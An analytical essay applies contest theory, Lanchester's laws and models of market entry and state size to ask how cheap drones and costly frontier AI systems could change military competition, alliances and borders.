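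It isn't clear which formula suits a war with drones. By Hirshleifer's test, the ratio form fits better when information is good, and Davis thinks cheap sensors have made it very hard to gather a force unseen. But he doubts that the battlefield will ever be transparent, because of bad weather, jamming and deception.

Ewerhart notes that several economists have proposed modifying the difference form because it doesn't respond well to changes in scale. A value of k that was right when each side had dozens of weapons is likely to be too high when each has thousands.

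### What numbers are worth in battle

Contest success functions skip the fighting and go straight to the odds. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for the fighting itself. They give the rate at which each side loses units, where e is the effectiveness of one unit:

- Square law: side 1 loses e₂m₂ units per day, so e₁m₁² − e₂m₂² stays constant.
- Linear law: side 1 loses e₂m₁m₂ units per day, so e₁m₁ − e₂m₂ stays constant.

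The square law describes aimed fire, where every survivor can pick a target and several can shoot at the same one. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the linear law to ancient hand-to-hand combat and to modern indirect fire, such as shelling an area without seeing the targets. Shells fired blindly hit more soldiers when more soldiers are in the area, so a large army loses part of the benefit of its size.

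Under the square law, the side with the larger em² wins, where e is the effectiveness of each unit and m is the number of units. Under the linear law, the side with the larger em wins. In *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008), an army outnumbered two to one must be four times as effective per unit to force a stalemate under the square law. An army outnumbered three to one must be nine times as effective under the square law, but only three times as effective under the linear law. The same arithmetic applies to expensive weapons. If two sides have equal budgets and one buys drones at three times the price, each of its drones must be nine times as effective to force a stalemate in aimed fire, where the square law applies, or three times as effective in unaimed fire, where the linear law applies.

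The two laws also predict different losses for the winner. Suppose 300 drones fight 100 equally good ones until the smaller force is gone. The larger force loses 17 drones under the square law and 100 under the linear law. A small polity that hopes to deter conquest by threatening heavy losses is therefore much better off where the linear law holds.

Cutting the unit cost equally for both sides changes neither who wins nor the cost of the winner's losses. At a unit cost of 10, the winner loses about 17 drones, which cost about 172. If the unit cost falls to 1 and 3,000 drones fight 1,000, the winner loses about 172 drones, which again cost about 172.

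Lanchester's laws have a mixed record against real battles. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reviews the tests. In 1954 J. H. Engel found that the square law fitted the daily strength of the American force on Iwo Jima. A 2022 re-examination found that the square law accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the data, a logarithmic version for 94 per cent and the linear law for 90 per cent. When three different laws fit that well, a good fit is weak evidence for any of them. For the battle of Kursk in 1943, where historians have two weeks of records for both armies, the basic laws failed. Researchers then split the battle into phases and gave different forces different weights, but still found no statistically significant relationship.

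The laws also assume a steady stream of fire. Davis argues that drones should be modelled like missiles, which arrive in salvos, steer themselves towards the target and can be shot down on the way. He uses the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who found that fleets should spread their strength across more, less capable ships, though he had expected to show the opposite. If a dispersed force fires first, with more missiles than the defence can stop, it can destroy a stronger fleet.

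Suppose a fleet has ten ships, each of which can stop three missiles and sinks after two hits. A salvo of 30 does no damage, and a salvo of 32 sinks one ship. If missiles and interceptors both become ten times cheaper, so that the attacker fires 320 and the fleet can stop 300, twenty missiles get through and sink all ten ships. The attacker's advantage is still about 7 per cent, but the damage has grown from one ship to the whole fleet because the ships did not get cheaper, whereas the cancellation result assumed that everything would. Where munitions become cheap and their targets stay expensive, the absolute gap between attack and defence matters, much as it does in a difference contest.

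Cheap drones also make it harder to use large numbers of troops. An army has to gather soldiers to take a position, but drones can then kill them, which Davis calls the "mass effect". Troops therefore have to stay dispersed until they have suppressed the enemy's sensors and drones, come together briefly to attack, and scatter again. In his view, Lanchester's laws apply only during that brief concentration, and the salvo equations apply the rest of the time. The drones themselves can converge from scattered launch sites, so the side with more drones may benefit from concentrating them in the air but be unable to exploit this on the ground.

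### Whether large numbers remove luck

Lanchester's equations leave no room for luck, so Hirshleifer treated them as the extreme case of a ratio contest. In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) argues that this can be misleading, because the equations approximate a random process well only if the armies are large and unevenly matched.

Cheap force makes armies larger, which could make a given numerical advantage more decisive. In a random version of the square law, each side's risk of suffering the next loss is proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. In this model, a force of 12 beats an equally good force of 10 about 77 per cent of the time, and a force of 120 beats an equally good force of 100 about 99 per cent of the time. The ratio is the same, but lucky and unlucky shots tend to even out when more units are fighting.

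Good and bad luck even out across a large fleet only if each drone's luck is independent of the others'. A new jamming method, a week of fog or a flaw in guidance software that every drone runs could disable half of a fleet, whatever its size. The effect of such shared luck grows in proportion to the force. Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive the ratio form from that assumption, and the difference form from luck whose effect stays the same size however large the forces become. Independent luck falls between these cases because its total effect grows, but more slowly than the force. The effect of a shared price cut therefore depends largely on whether drones fail independently or together.

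Hwang's estimates offer some evidence from older wars. He constructed a general formula with a parameter that equals 0 for the difference form and 1 for the ratio form. If each unit's luck were independent, the parameter would be about 0.5. Using data on 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, he estimated it at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22, which is close to the ratio form and nearly three standard errors from 0.5. This suggests that a given ratio of numbers was worth no more in large battles than in small ones. Hwang calls his preference for the ratio form tentative, and the difference form predicted almost as many results correctly, 65 per cent against 68. These battles may also be a poor guide to drone warfare because musketeers could panic or get wet together, although drones that share software could also fail together.

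His estimates of decisiveness vary much more. For the seventeenth-century battles he found an r of about 0.70, which means an army with twice as many soldiers won 62 per cent of the time. For 188 observations from the Second World War he found an r of 3.42, which means a side with a twofold advantage won 91 per cent of the time. The first sample counts soldiers and the second uses an index of combat power, so changes in warfare may not explain the whole difference. Even with an r of 3.42, a side with a budget of 60 against 50 would win only 65 per cent of the time.

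These estimates are for battles, and a war can be more decisive than the battles in it. If a war consisted of nine independent battles and went to the side that won most of them, a side with a 62 per cent chance of winning each battle would have a 77 per cent chance of winning the war. Few other estimates exist, which Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, attribute to scarce battle data and the difficulty of comparing formulas that are all nonlinear. There seem to be no estimates for drone warfare.

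Production figures are much easier to find, and they are rising. In 2025 Davis wrote that Ukraine, with the world's 57th largest economy, could afford to make four million drones a year, and he expects output to keep growing. He cites William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient engines increased the demand for coal. The ratio contest also predicts more drones, and it specifies how many: at a tenth of the price, each side buys ten times as many and spends the same amount. Output would therefore be expected to rise even if the price cut helped nobody. Davis asks what would happen if China started to mass-produce military drones. If it sold them to every side at the same price, the ratio contest predicts larger arsenals and unchanged odds. Cheap drones would make China dominant only if it paid less for them than its rivals do, or if battles were decisive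 enough to turn a modest lead into near-certain victory.

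## How a higher entry price limits the number of contenders

The calculations for a shared price cut left out the fixed cost of entering the contest. With that cost included, cheaper units can make a poor actor stronger than before and still leave it further behind richer rivals.

Suppose a rich actor has a budget of 100 and a poor one has 10. An old kind of force costs 1 per unit and needs no development. A new kind costs 0.1 per unit, but each actor must first pay its own fixed development cost.

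| What they buy | Rich actor's units | Poor actor's units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old force | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 |
| New force, fixed cost 5 | 950 | 50 | 19 to 1 |
| New force, fixed cost 8 | 920 | 20 | 46 to 1 |
| New force, fixed cost 10 | 900 | 0 | – |

At a fixed cost of 5, the poor actor has five times as many units as before, but its chance of winning a ratio contest with r equal to 1 falls from 9 per cent to 5 per cent. This is because the fixed cost takes half of its budget and a twentieth of the rich actor's. Cutting the unit cost further, to 0.01, doesn't help, because the rich actor then has 9,500 units and the poor actor has 500, which is still a ratio of 19 to 1.

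The poor actor can always keep its old force. If one new unit fights as well as one old unit, switching makes the actor stronger only if the fixed cost is below 9. At a fixed cost of 10, the actor can't buy any new units, and its ten old units have about a 1 per cent chance of beating 900 new ones.

A poor actor's absolute strength still matters, even when it is more heavily outnumbered. Fifty drones can do five times as much damage as ten to an invader's ships and soldiers, whose price has not fallen. Being more heavily outnumbered hurts most if the rich actor can use its extra drones to destroy the poor actor's drones before they reach anything valuable.

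### How many contenders a prize can support

Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, gives a formula for more than two rivals, which he credits to Pérez-Castrillo and Verdier. If N equal contenders compete for a prize worth V, each can expect to keep this much after paying for its force:

V × (N − r(N − 1)) / N²

When r is 1, this comes to V/N². For example, five contenders for a prize of 100 each win 20 on average, spend 16 on force and keep 4. If each also has to pay a fixed cost F to take part, entering is worthwhile only if V/N² is at least F, so:

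N ≤ √(V/F)

In Corchón's own version, contenders give up the income they could earn from productive work instead of paying a fixed cost. Their number is the square root of the ratio of the prize to that income. A fixed cost affects the decision to enter in the same way.

With a prize of 100, a fixed cost of 1 allows ten contenders, a fixed cost of 4 allows five and a fixed cost of 25 allows two. Quadrupling the fixed cost therefore halves the number of contenders. As with two rivals, the unit cost doesn't affect this number if all contenders share it. A higher fixed cost doesn't affect it either if the prize grows in proportion.

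A higher fixed cost also shifts spending from force to development. Five contenders who each face a fixed cost of 4 spend a total of 80 on force and 20 on development. Two contenders who each face a fixed cost of 25 spend a total of 50 on force and 50 on development. In both cases, total spending equals the value of the prize.

Even if entry is free, fewer rivals can coexist in a more decisive contest, meaning one with a higher r. When r is above 1, a contender loses money unless it wins at least (r − 1)/r of the time. At r = 1.5 that minimum is one-third, so at most three contenders can coexist. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* uses the same minimum share to prove that rivals can't settle on fixed budgets when r is above 2. The table shows the largest number of equal contenders for a prize of 100.

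| Decisiveness | F = 0 | F = 1 | F = 4 | F = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | no limit | 32 | 9 | 2 |
| r = 1 | no limit | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| r = 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first row matches Hwang's estimate for seventeenth-century battles. His estimate for the Second World War, 3.42, is too high for the formula to apply.

Real contenders are rarely equal, and the weaker ones drop out first. Corchón works out who stays when r is 1 and entry is free. A contender facing two rivals with a unit cost of 1 drops out if its own unit cost is 2 or more. Against three such rivals, it drops out at 1.5 or more. Valuing the prize half as much has the same effect as doubling the unit cost. This may help small states, since a country fighting for its survival probably has more at stake than its attackers. A fixed cost F makes it harder to stay in. At r = 1, a contender needs at least a √(F/V) chance of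 winning a prize worth V, which is 20 per cent when F is 4 per cent of V and 50 per cent when F is 25 per cent of V.

These limits apply to actors that have not yet paid. If five states each paid 4 to enter and the price then rises to 25, none of them has a reason to leave, because they can't get their money back. But a newcomer would have to pay 25. A rising entry price therefore protects incumbents until their systems become obsolete and they have to pay again.

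The formula also assumes that an actor loses nothing by staying out. A state that expects rivals to exploit its weakness may pay more to enter than the prize alone would justify. If staying out means a loss of 20, four contenders will pay a fixed cost of 25, compared with only two when staying out carries no loss.

A state that can't afford to compete for the leading position may still survive, because it only has to make its own territory too costly to conquer. The formula √(V/F) applies to rivals for a single prize, such as control of a region, so it is better read as a limit on the number of leading powers than on the number of independent states.

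### When rivals raise the entry price themselves

The discussion so far has treated the fixed cost as set by technology, like the price of a test range. The economist John Sutton studied industries where competitors push the fixed cost up. He called this spending "endogenous sunk costs". It is sunk because a firm can't recover the money if it leaves the industry, and endogenous because firms choose how much to spend.

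Ford and Stern (2011) restate Sutton's result in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*. If technology alone sets the entry cost, the number of firms equals the square root of the ratio of market size to that cost. This matches the contest formula because both models divide a fixed total in the same way. In the simplest version of Sutton's model, customers spend a fixed total, and each firm's share of that spending equals its share of output. In a contest with r = 1, each contender's share of the prize equals its share of total force.

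Above a certain market size, however, firms start to outspend each other on research or advertising, and a bigger market no longer attracts more of them. In Ford and Stern's example, the basic entry cost is 101, and firms start to escalate at a market size of about 1,000, which has room for three of them. If the entry cost stayed at 101, a market of 4,000 would hold six firms, but once firms escalate, Ford and Stern's equations leave room for fewer than three. Customers still gain because quality improves faster than prices rise, whereas an arms race has no such customers to benefit.

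*Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007) reviews later research on why some industries are much more concentrated than others. The paper doesn't deal with armies, but a small change to the contest model produces a similar result. Suppose each contender divides its budget between developing its weapons and building them, and that quadrupling development spending doubles the effectiveness of each unit. If r was initially 1, each contender's total budget then works as it would in a contest with r equal to 1.5. At most three contenders can coexist, however valuable the prize. When the prize rises from 100 to 1,000, each of the three increases its development spending from about 11 to about 111.

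How many rivals can coexist now depends on how steeply effectiveness rises with development spending. Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that doubling an AI model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. If doubling effectiveness takes a thousand times the spending, about eleven contenders can coexist. But a model's general performance isn't the same as its military effectiveness. A slightly better model may find a flaw in an enemy's software that the next best model misses, in which case a small lead in performance could give a large military advantage.

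The evidence from the AI industry is mixed. The entry price for frontier developers has risen. Goldstein and Salib put the cost of training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at roughly $100 million, and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. Yet the market has become less concentrated. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a preprint on the prices of AI services, calculates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65 to 34 per cent in three years, while the Chinese firm DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 per cent in eighteen months. The preprint's measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, fell by 54 per cent, which is equivalent to a market going from just over two equal firms to just under five.

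These figures cover the market for running models, where many customers buy cheap models well behind the frontier. Fewer companies compete at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI, while Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* names only OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies that define the course of AI. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found fierce competition among the leading developers, but also economies of scale that might concentrate the market later.

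A fixed cost can keep most competitors out even when it is small compared with revenue. Goldstein and Salib argue that even a $1 billion training run is affordable for a company like OpenAI, which expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025 and spent perhaps $5 billion on running its models. Yet if $13 billion were the whole market and $1 billion the whole fixed cost, the square-root formula would leave room for only three firms. The true market is larger, but so is the true fixed cost, because developers also pay for experiments and failed attempts.

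Their better argument is that two start-ups overtook Google, even though in 2017 Google had money and computing power, and its own researchers had just invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Both start-ups did, however, later use money from large technology companies. Sutton's model can predict a limit on the number of leaders without predicting who they will be.

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects drone warfare to consolidate as the internet industry did, with a few giants replacing many small players. He thinks AI superpowers will need to invest on the scale of the Cold War nuclear programmes. He calls it "flatly wrong" to think that drones inherently favour small countries, and attributes Ukraine's success to Russia's incompetence and inferior AI as well as Ukrainian ingenuity. But he also expects many second-tier powers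 to acquire significant AI-drone forces, because drone designs, chips and open-weight models are already widely available. Both predictions could come true if only the leaders have to pay the rising entry price.

### When followers pay less than the leader

Suppose the first developer of a system pays 25 and each follower can copy it for a tenth of that, 2.5. (A tenth is Davis's rough figure for DeepSeek-V3.) With a prize of 100, six contenders can now compete, because each expects about 2.8 before subtracting its fixed cost. The first developer expects the same 2.8, after spending 25.

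The originator would develop the system only if its temporary lead repaid the difference. Suppose the prize arrives evenly over the system's useful life, and the originator receives all of it until the copies appear. The originator then breaks even if its lead lasts 23 per cent of that life, or five and a half months for a system that stays useful for two years.

Two originators would find it much harder, because if both pay 25, they break even only if nobody ever copies them, and any copying leaves both with a loss. Cheap copying could therefore give many countries access to today's systems while reducing the number willing to pay for the next ones. Commercial customers can make up for this, but they may not stay long. A commentary that Willison (2026) posted in June warned that developers recover a significant fraction of their training costs in the few months after release, before competition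 emerges and margins shrink.

Goldstein and Salib write that developers of open-weight models consistently release systems about six months behind the frontier. They attribute this to the small returns from extra computing power and to better training methods, which halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance every eight months.

Better methods can't explain a tenfold saving in so short a time. At the rate methods improve, a fixed cost of 25 falls to about 15 in six months, which is still too high for a third contender to enter, and takes more than two years to fall to 2.5. Goldstein and Salib cite DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train, but it was released more than a year and a half after GPT-4. The $5 million also excludes the research that led to the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now train a similar model for about that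 price because the research is public.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is more sceptical. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Inventing better methods is unlikely to be enough to make up for such a gap, since testing new ideas itself takes a lot of computing power and the richest developers can hire the best researchers.

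Followers can copy ideas instead. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, several competitors produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. But a new training run might take three months, during which the leaders move further ahead. They can also copy the followers' ideas.

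The most promising shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of distilling its Claude models. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. A distilled model that uses nearly as many parameters at a time scored 62.1 per cent, and one that uses about a twenty-fifth as many scored 33.8 per cent. An Epoch AI author guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed by a factor of several, but not by a factor of ten. If the saving were fivefold, a follower would pay 5 in the example, and four contenders could compete instead of six.

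A thief who copies the trained model itself avoids the cost of training and gets a frontier system with no lag. But the stolen model doesn't come with the staff, experiments and data needed to build the next one, so the thief has to steal again or fall behind.

Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have stayed behind the frontier by a roughly constant time, even though the gap in training computation has grown. The effect of a constant lag in a war depends on the type of contest. If the effectiveness of frontier systems doubles every year, a six-month lead always makes each of the leader's units 41 per cent more effective than the follower's. In a ratio contest with r equal to 1 and equal budgets, the leader's chance of winning stays at 59 per cent. In a difference contest, its advantage keeps growing because the absolute gap in effectiveness doubles every year.

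The lag could also change if companies stop publishing their models. Epoch AI reports that Meta, once a prominent champion of open models, moved towards closed ones and then apparently planned to release open versions "eventually", while Baidu went from closed to open after DeepSeek's success. A small polity can keep using any model it has downloaded, but it depends on companies choosing to publish newer ones.

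Followers also need a base of scientists and factories to build on. According to Gross, in *Comment on Scharre*, Germany led in military technology at the start of the Second World War and the United States led by the end, but the Americans already had that base. Money doesn't guarantee success either. Gross mentions the US Army's Future Combat Systems and the Coast Guard's Deepwater programme, two attempts to connect many systems into one, which failed because they were too complex. If half of all such programmes failed, a fixed cost of 4 would discourage entry about as much as a cost of 8 with guaranteed success, leaving room for three successful contenders instead of five.

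Money alone may not be enough to become a contender. Ferguson thinks that China, despite its factories, is short of military data for training AI because it has not fought a war since 1979, and that Ukraine has the best such data in the world. Allied states could share the financial costs, as Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes for an open model one or two steps behind the frontier.

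### Export controls and small models

Governments can make copying more expensive through export controls on advanced chips, which raise a rival's fixed cost and lengthen the leader's profitable lead. If the controls raised the follower's price from 2.5 to 10 in the example, the number of contenders would fall from six to three.

Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls on chips and China's slow progress in making its own. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap may be widening. But Chinese developers can still smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, and in the longer run China may make enough of its own.

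American chip export policy has also changed direction. Gupta and Reddie (2026) recount in *The LLM Mirage* that in January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued rules that gave trusted allies easy access to advanced chips and set quotas for many other countries. Within four months it announced it would withdraw them. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. For a country under a quota, the entry price depended partly on its relations with Washington and could change within months.

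Gupta and Reddie's main objection is that controls on computing power miss many military uses of AI. Some of these uses don't require a frontier model. Ukraine's army, for example, runs models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin processors with roughly a fourteenth of an H200's power. Zhousidun, a Chinese-made dataset, trains software to recognise radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

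These examples show that the entry price is low for recognising targets and guiding weapons. They are much weaker evidence that it is low for breaking into defended computer networks or planning a campaign, where general ability may matter more. The number of contenders could therefore differ greatly between a contest over a border and one over computer networks, even in the same war.

### Renting from a private supplier

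An actor that can't afford to develop a system may be able to rent it. The poor actor's budget of 10 would all go to the fixed cost of 10, leaving nothing for units. But if a supplier rents out the new force at 0.2 per unit, twice its marginal cost, the poor actor can have 50 units, as many as it could have built itself with a fixed cost of 5. The rich actor still does better to build, since it can build 900 units but rent only 500. At these prices, any actor with a budget below 20 does better to rent.

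Without competition, the supplier could charge the poor actor almost 1 per unit, ten times the marginal cost, before the actor went back to the old force. So far, competition among suppliers has worked in small customers' favour. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) for its o3 model, but only $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025.

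Renters also risk being cut off by the supplier. With 50 rented units against 900, the poor actor wins about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if it relies on its old force. Even if a cut-off would leave it with nothing, renting is the better choice unless the chance of a cut-off is above 79 per cent. But a cut-off is most likely in the war for which the actor needs the force, especially if the supplier's home government sides with its enemy.

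Rich customers also face this problem, as the Pentagon found in its dispute with Anthropic. But the Pentagon can afford to switch suppliers or fund its own system, while a small polity that depends on one company has little to bargain with.

Suppliers and governments may also deny some customers the strongest models, particularly for cyber operations. Epoch AI notes that leading developers could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which would also make distillation harder. The commentary on Willison's blog objected that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve only a hundred or so companies approved by the US government.

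Restricting access can therefore reduce the number of suppliers as well as customers. Under Sutton's basic formula, if approved customers make up a quarter of the original market, they can support half as many suppliers. A government could prevent this by paying for the lost sales, but taxpayers would then bear part of the fixed cost that foreign customers would have covered.

Open-weight models partly reduce a state's dependence on suppliers, who can then withhold only the chips. A small guidance model that runs on a drone's own processor needs no supplier once it is installed. For more demanding work, a state that American companies turn away could go to a Chinese company. Epoch AI notes that several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, which offers access to many developers' models, are Chinese. But a Chinese company could also cut the state off, perhaps on orders from Beijing.

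## What the size-of-states model says about borders and alliances

Instead of renting a frontier system it can't afford to develop, a country can share the cost with an ally, or merge with a neighbour so that more taxpayers pay for the same system. In *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (2000, final version 2006), Alesina and Spolaore worked out how many states people would choose to have when they need protection from foreigners. The paper doesn't consider AI. The application to frontier systems is new, and all the numbers used here are invented.

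### How voters choose the number of states

The model spreads the world's population evenly along a line of length 1, and people who live far apart want different policies. Borders divide the line into states, and the citizens of each state vote to put their government in the middle. A citizen loses g for every unit of distance from the government, so g measures the heterogeneity cost. A government costs K however many people it serves, and all its citizens pay the same tax.

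In the model, any two people in the world may meet, and each pair has resources of 2e to divide. Citizens of the same state always split them equally. Citizens of different states usually do too, but with probability p they are in conflict. Each person's share then depends on what the two states spend on defence, as in a ratio contest with r equal to 1. "Conflict" includes threats and hard bargaining over trade as well as war.

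Once the borders are settled, citizens vote on defence. If every state contains a share s of the world's population, each spends this much per head:

(1 − s)pe/2

Larger states spend less per head because fewer of the people their citizens meet are foreigners. A single world state would spend nothing. Voters can also create or abolish a state if a majority agrees in every state whose borders would move. The number of equal states that survives such votes is the whole number closest to:

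N = √((g − pe)/(2K))

With g = 3, e = 2, p = 0.5 and K = 0.01, the world has ten states. An eleventh would raise everyone's taxes by 0.0145, of which 0.01 pays for the extra government and the rest for extra defence. The median voter would be closer to a government but values that at only 0.0136, so the proposal fails. In a world of nine states, adding a tenth would raise taxes by 0.0156, but the median voter would value the shorter distance at 0.0167, so the proposal would pass.

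The term pe lowers the number of states because every new border turns some fellow citizens into foreigners. If pe were as large as g, only one state would remain.

### Adding the cost of frontier force

In the published model, K covers things like courts and tax offices, and defence has no fixed cost. Suppose a state now can't defend itself without a frontier system, which costs F to develop. Every state then has to pay K + F, whatever its size. In the table, g stays at 3 and e at 2.

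| Case | K + F | p | States | Other defence per head | Total tax per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Each state develops a frontier system | 0.04 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Each state copies one for a tenth of the cost | 0.013 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Conflict twice as likely | 0.01 | 1 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Frontier system and more conflict | 0.04 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.91 |

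Quadrupling the fixed cost halves the number of states, as it does the number of contenders for a prize. Cheap copying prevents most of that drop, as long as someone still pays for the original.

A state could also refuse to pay for both the frontier system and other defence. In the world of five states, these cost 0.15 and 0.40 per head, so refusing would save each citizen 0.55. But each citizen would lose 0.80 because the state would lose every dispute with foreigners, so they are better off paying.

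Cheaper weapons, by contrast, do not change the number of states. As in other ratio contests, a price cut that everyone shares does not change each side's odds of winning or its spending, so voters have no new reason to merge or split states. This holds only if small states pay the same price as large ones.

The small attack drone gives states little reason to merge, because its entry cost of about $7 million is tiny compared with the cost of running a government. Frontier systems create pressure to merge, but only if a state can't defend itself without them. AI might also make civil administration cheaper, which would lower K. But if AI halved K in the example while adding 0.03 for the frontier system, the world would still have five states.

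### What AI might do to disagreement

The heterogeneity cost could rise or fall. In *Nation Building and AI*, Fouka and Reich (2024) consider how governments might use AI in schools to give people a common identity. They call their discussion speculative, but they base it on studies of earlier policies. In France, laws of 1833 brought primary schools that taught in French to municipalities with more than 500 inhabitants. The schools made local speech more uniform and strengthened national identification well into the twentieth century. Secondary-school pupils in the Mexican city of Puebla became more likely to identify with Mexican culture after a tour of museums and monuments that lasted only five hours.

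AI could make such policies cheaper. A ministry could generate lessons that put the national story into every subject, and language tutoring could adapt to each pupil. The ministry would also depend less on teachers, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. In the 1970s a Finnish municipality tried a Marxist-Leninist curriculum on fifth-graders, but teachers kept it from the ninth-graders. Fouka and Reich expect a larger effect from better education in general, because it could narrow the gaps in schooling and income that often follow ethnic or religious lines.

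They also see ways AI could drive people apart. Schooling unifies a country partly because everyone goes through the same thing, and personalised lessons weaken that effect. Pressure to conform can also backfire. After the First World War, some American states banned German from schools, and the affected children of German immigrants were later more likely to marry within their own group and less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. AI also can't easily learn which lessons create loyalty, because loyalty is much harder to test than arithmetic.

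In the example with K at 0.01, lowering g from 3 to 2 would reduce the number of states from ten to seven, and raising it to 5 would increase it to fourteen. To cancel the frontier system's effect and restore ten states, g would have to triple to 9.

However, the model applies one g to the whole world, while schools work within existing borders. A government that makes its own citizens more alike may also make them less like their neighbours. That would make the country harder to split, but harder to merge with another. Nation building with AI therefore seems more likely to preserve today's borders than to produce larger states. It would also be slow, since schools take a generation to change a population, while drone designs can change within months.

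### What autonomous weapons might do to conflict

*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation for RAND's graduate school, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. According to the dissertation, autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising its political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed.

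Both sides can't become more likely to win at the same time, so the mechanism of better prospects requires one side to adopt the weapons faster or both sides to overrate them. Lower costs, however, can tempt both sides at once. Evidence for the political mechanism is weak, because robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for military intervention in the dissertation's survey scenario, where moral arguments had the most influence.

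Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, expects that replacing soldiers with machines will make conflict more frequent but less definitive. On his account, wars often begin because each side is unsure how strong and how determined the other is, and they end when fighting has resolved that uncertainty. A battle between machines still reveals something about strength. But losing machines is a smaller sacrifice than losing people, so a side that accepts such losses reveals little about its determination.

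More frequent and less definitive conflict would have opposite effects on borders. Adding the decisiveness parameter r to Alesina and Spolaore's model, which they fix at 1, changes the number of states to:

N = √((g − rpe)/(2K))

If p doubled from 0.5 to 1 and r halved from 1 to 0.5, the world would still have ten states. This calculation treats Gartzke's "less definitive" as a lower r. He may also mean that wars leave disputes unresolved, which the formula can't represent.

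Autonomous weapons could also reduce conflict. A government that loses a drone has less reason to retaliate than one that loses a pilot, and border surveillance drones make surprise attacks harder to prepare. Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at RAND examined six ways AI might contribute to a future war, including shifts in the balance of power, and concluded that AI probably wouldn't cause one.

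Even if p did fall, conflict might not decrease. Alesina and Spolaore show that peace leads large states to break up, so a larger share of meetings is between foreigners and can end in conflict. For instance, suppose e is 2.8 instead of 2, while g is still 3 and K is still 0.01. When p falls from 1 to 0.9, the number of states rises from three to five. The share of all meetings that end in conflict rises from 67 to 72 per cent, and defence spending per head rises from 0.93 to 1.01. This happens only when the states are large to begin with. In the main example, a fall in p reduces both conflict and defence spending.

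The link between danger and size doesn't depend entirely on the voting rule. In Alesina and Spolaore's simulations, the largest state that no region wants to leave also grows as p rises. A foreign threat gives regions a reason to stay, but Spolaore points out that it also makes the central government more determined to stop any region that does try to leave, so the two sides may spend more on fighting each other.

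### Sharing the cost without merging

The voting model offers a choice only between independence and a common government. Spolaore adds alliances, in a model with three equal populations at the corners of a triangle. The land between each pair produces output of L. Each population spends part of its output on weapons and consumes the rest. Any two rivals divide the land between them in proportion to their weapons, and a population can use the same weapons on both its borders.

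The table sets L at 36 and compares four arrangements between two of the populations, here called the partners. The third always stands alone.

| Arrangement | Weapons per partner | Third population's weapons | Consumption per partner | Third population's consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Non-aggression pact | 8 | 16 | 22 | 32 |
| Military alliance | 4 | 16 | 26 | 32 |
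| Political union | 9 | 18 | 27 | 18 |

Under a non-aggression pact, the partners split the land that lies between them equally and no longer arm against each other. The third population then has twice the weapons of either partner and takes two-thirds of the land on each of its borders. The partners lose land, but they save more on weapons than the land was worth.

In an alliance, the partners also pool their weapons against the third population. Together they have 8 weapons, which give them the same protection as the pact at half the cost. They stop at 8 because of free riding. A weapon that one partner builds also protects the other, but the builder counts only its own gain. A union counts the gain to both, builds 18 and recovers half of the land on its outer borders.

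If the partners can choose only between independence and union, they merge if each one's loss from disagreement is below 9, or L/4. Once an alliance is possible, a union gives each only 1 more than the alliance does, so they merge only if that loss is below 1, or L/36. If the members of a union also spend resources fighting over its policies, Spolaore finds that the loss grows by half, which lowers the limit from 1 to 2/3.

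Spolaore's model has no fixed cost. Suppose nobody can field useful weapons without a frontier system that costs 6. If each ally develops its own, it is left with 20, while each member of a union pays 3 and is left with 24. The allies would then merge at any heterogeneity cost below 4. But if they develop one system together without merging, each is left with 23, and they merge only if the heterogeneity cost is below 1, the same threshold as without the fixed cost. A rising fixed cost therefore makes mergers more likely only to the extent that allies do not share it.

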